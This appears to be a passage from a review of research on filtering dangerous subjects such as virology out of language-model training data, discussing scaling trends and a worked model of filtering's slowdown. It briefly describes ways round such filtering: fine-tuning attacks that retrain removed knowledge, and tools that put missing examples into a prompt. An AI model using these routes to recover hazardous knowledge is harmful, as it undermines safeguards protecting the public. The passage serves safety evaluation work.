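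### Scale could push either way

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues, who tested seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, offer a plausible explanation. A small model learns mostly the general structure of language, which it can get from any text. A larger model also learns the specifics of each subject, and it can't learn those if the subject has been filtered out of its training data.

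The researchers trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes, and GRAM's result for retained virology at 5 billion parameters was unexpectedly high, which they attribute to their training settings. The larger models also seemed harder to retrain, but some of that improvement may be due to a relatively weaker attack, because the attacker used half a million tokens at every size while the original training data grew.

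Even if the trend continues, it doesn't mean that larger filtered models are safer. Suppose that an unfiltered model's error on a subject falls with training compute *C* in proportion to C^(−α), while a filtered model's error falls more slowly, in proportion to C^(−β). If the two start level at C = 1, the filtered model matches an unfiltered one trained with C^(β/α), and filtering slows learning by a factor of

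C / C^(β/α) = C^(1 − β/α)

This slowdown keeps growing with compute as long as β is smaller than α, which is what Rathi and Radford found. But the filtered model's error keeps falling too. If β/α were 0.6, training with 100 times as much compute would make the slowdown about 6 times as large. The filtered model would also match an unfiltered model trained with 16 times as much compute as the one it matched before.

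Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Safety thresholds mostly concern what a model can help people do, not how far it lags behind an unfiltered counterpart. Filtered models can therefore fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts with each generation and still cross the threshold.

Rathi and Radford also suggest that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool puts in its prompt. Filtering would then become more effective as models grow, up to some size, and less effective after that. They recommend tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

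For a model with tools, the remaining benefit of filtering is the reduction measured without tools multiplied by the retained reduction, *R*. Scaling up the model could move these two numbers in opposite directions. If the reduction without tools doubled from 10 to 20 points but *R* fell from 60 to 20 per cent, the benefit would fall from 6 points to 4, even though filtering would look twice as effective in a test without tools.
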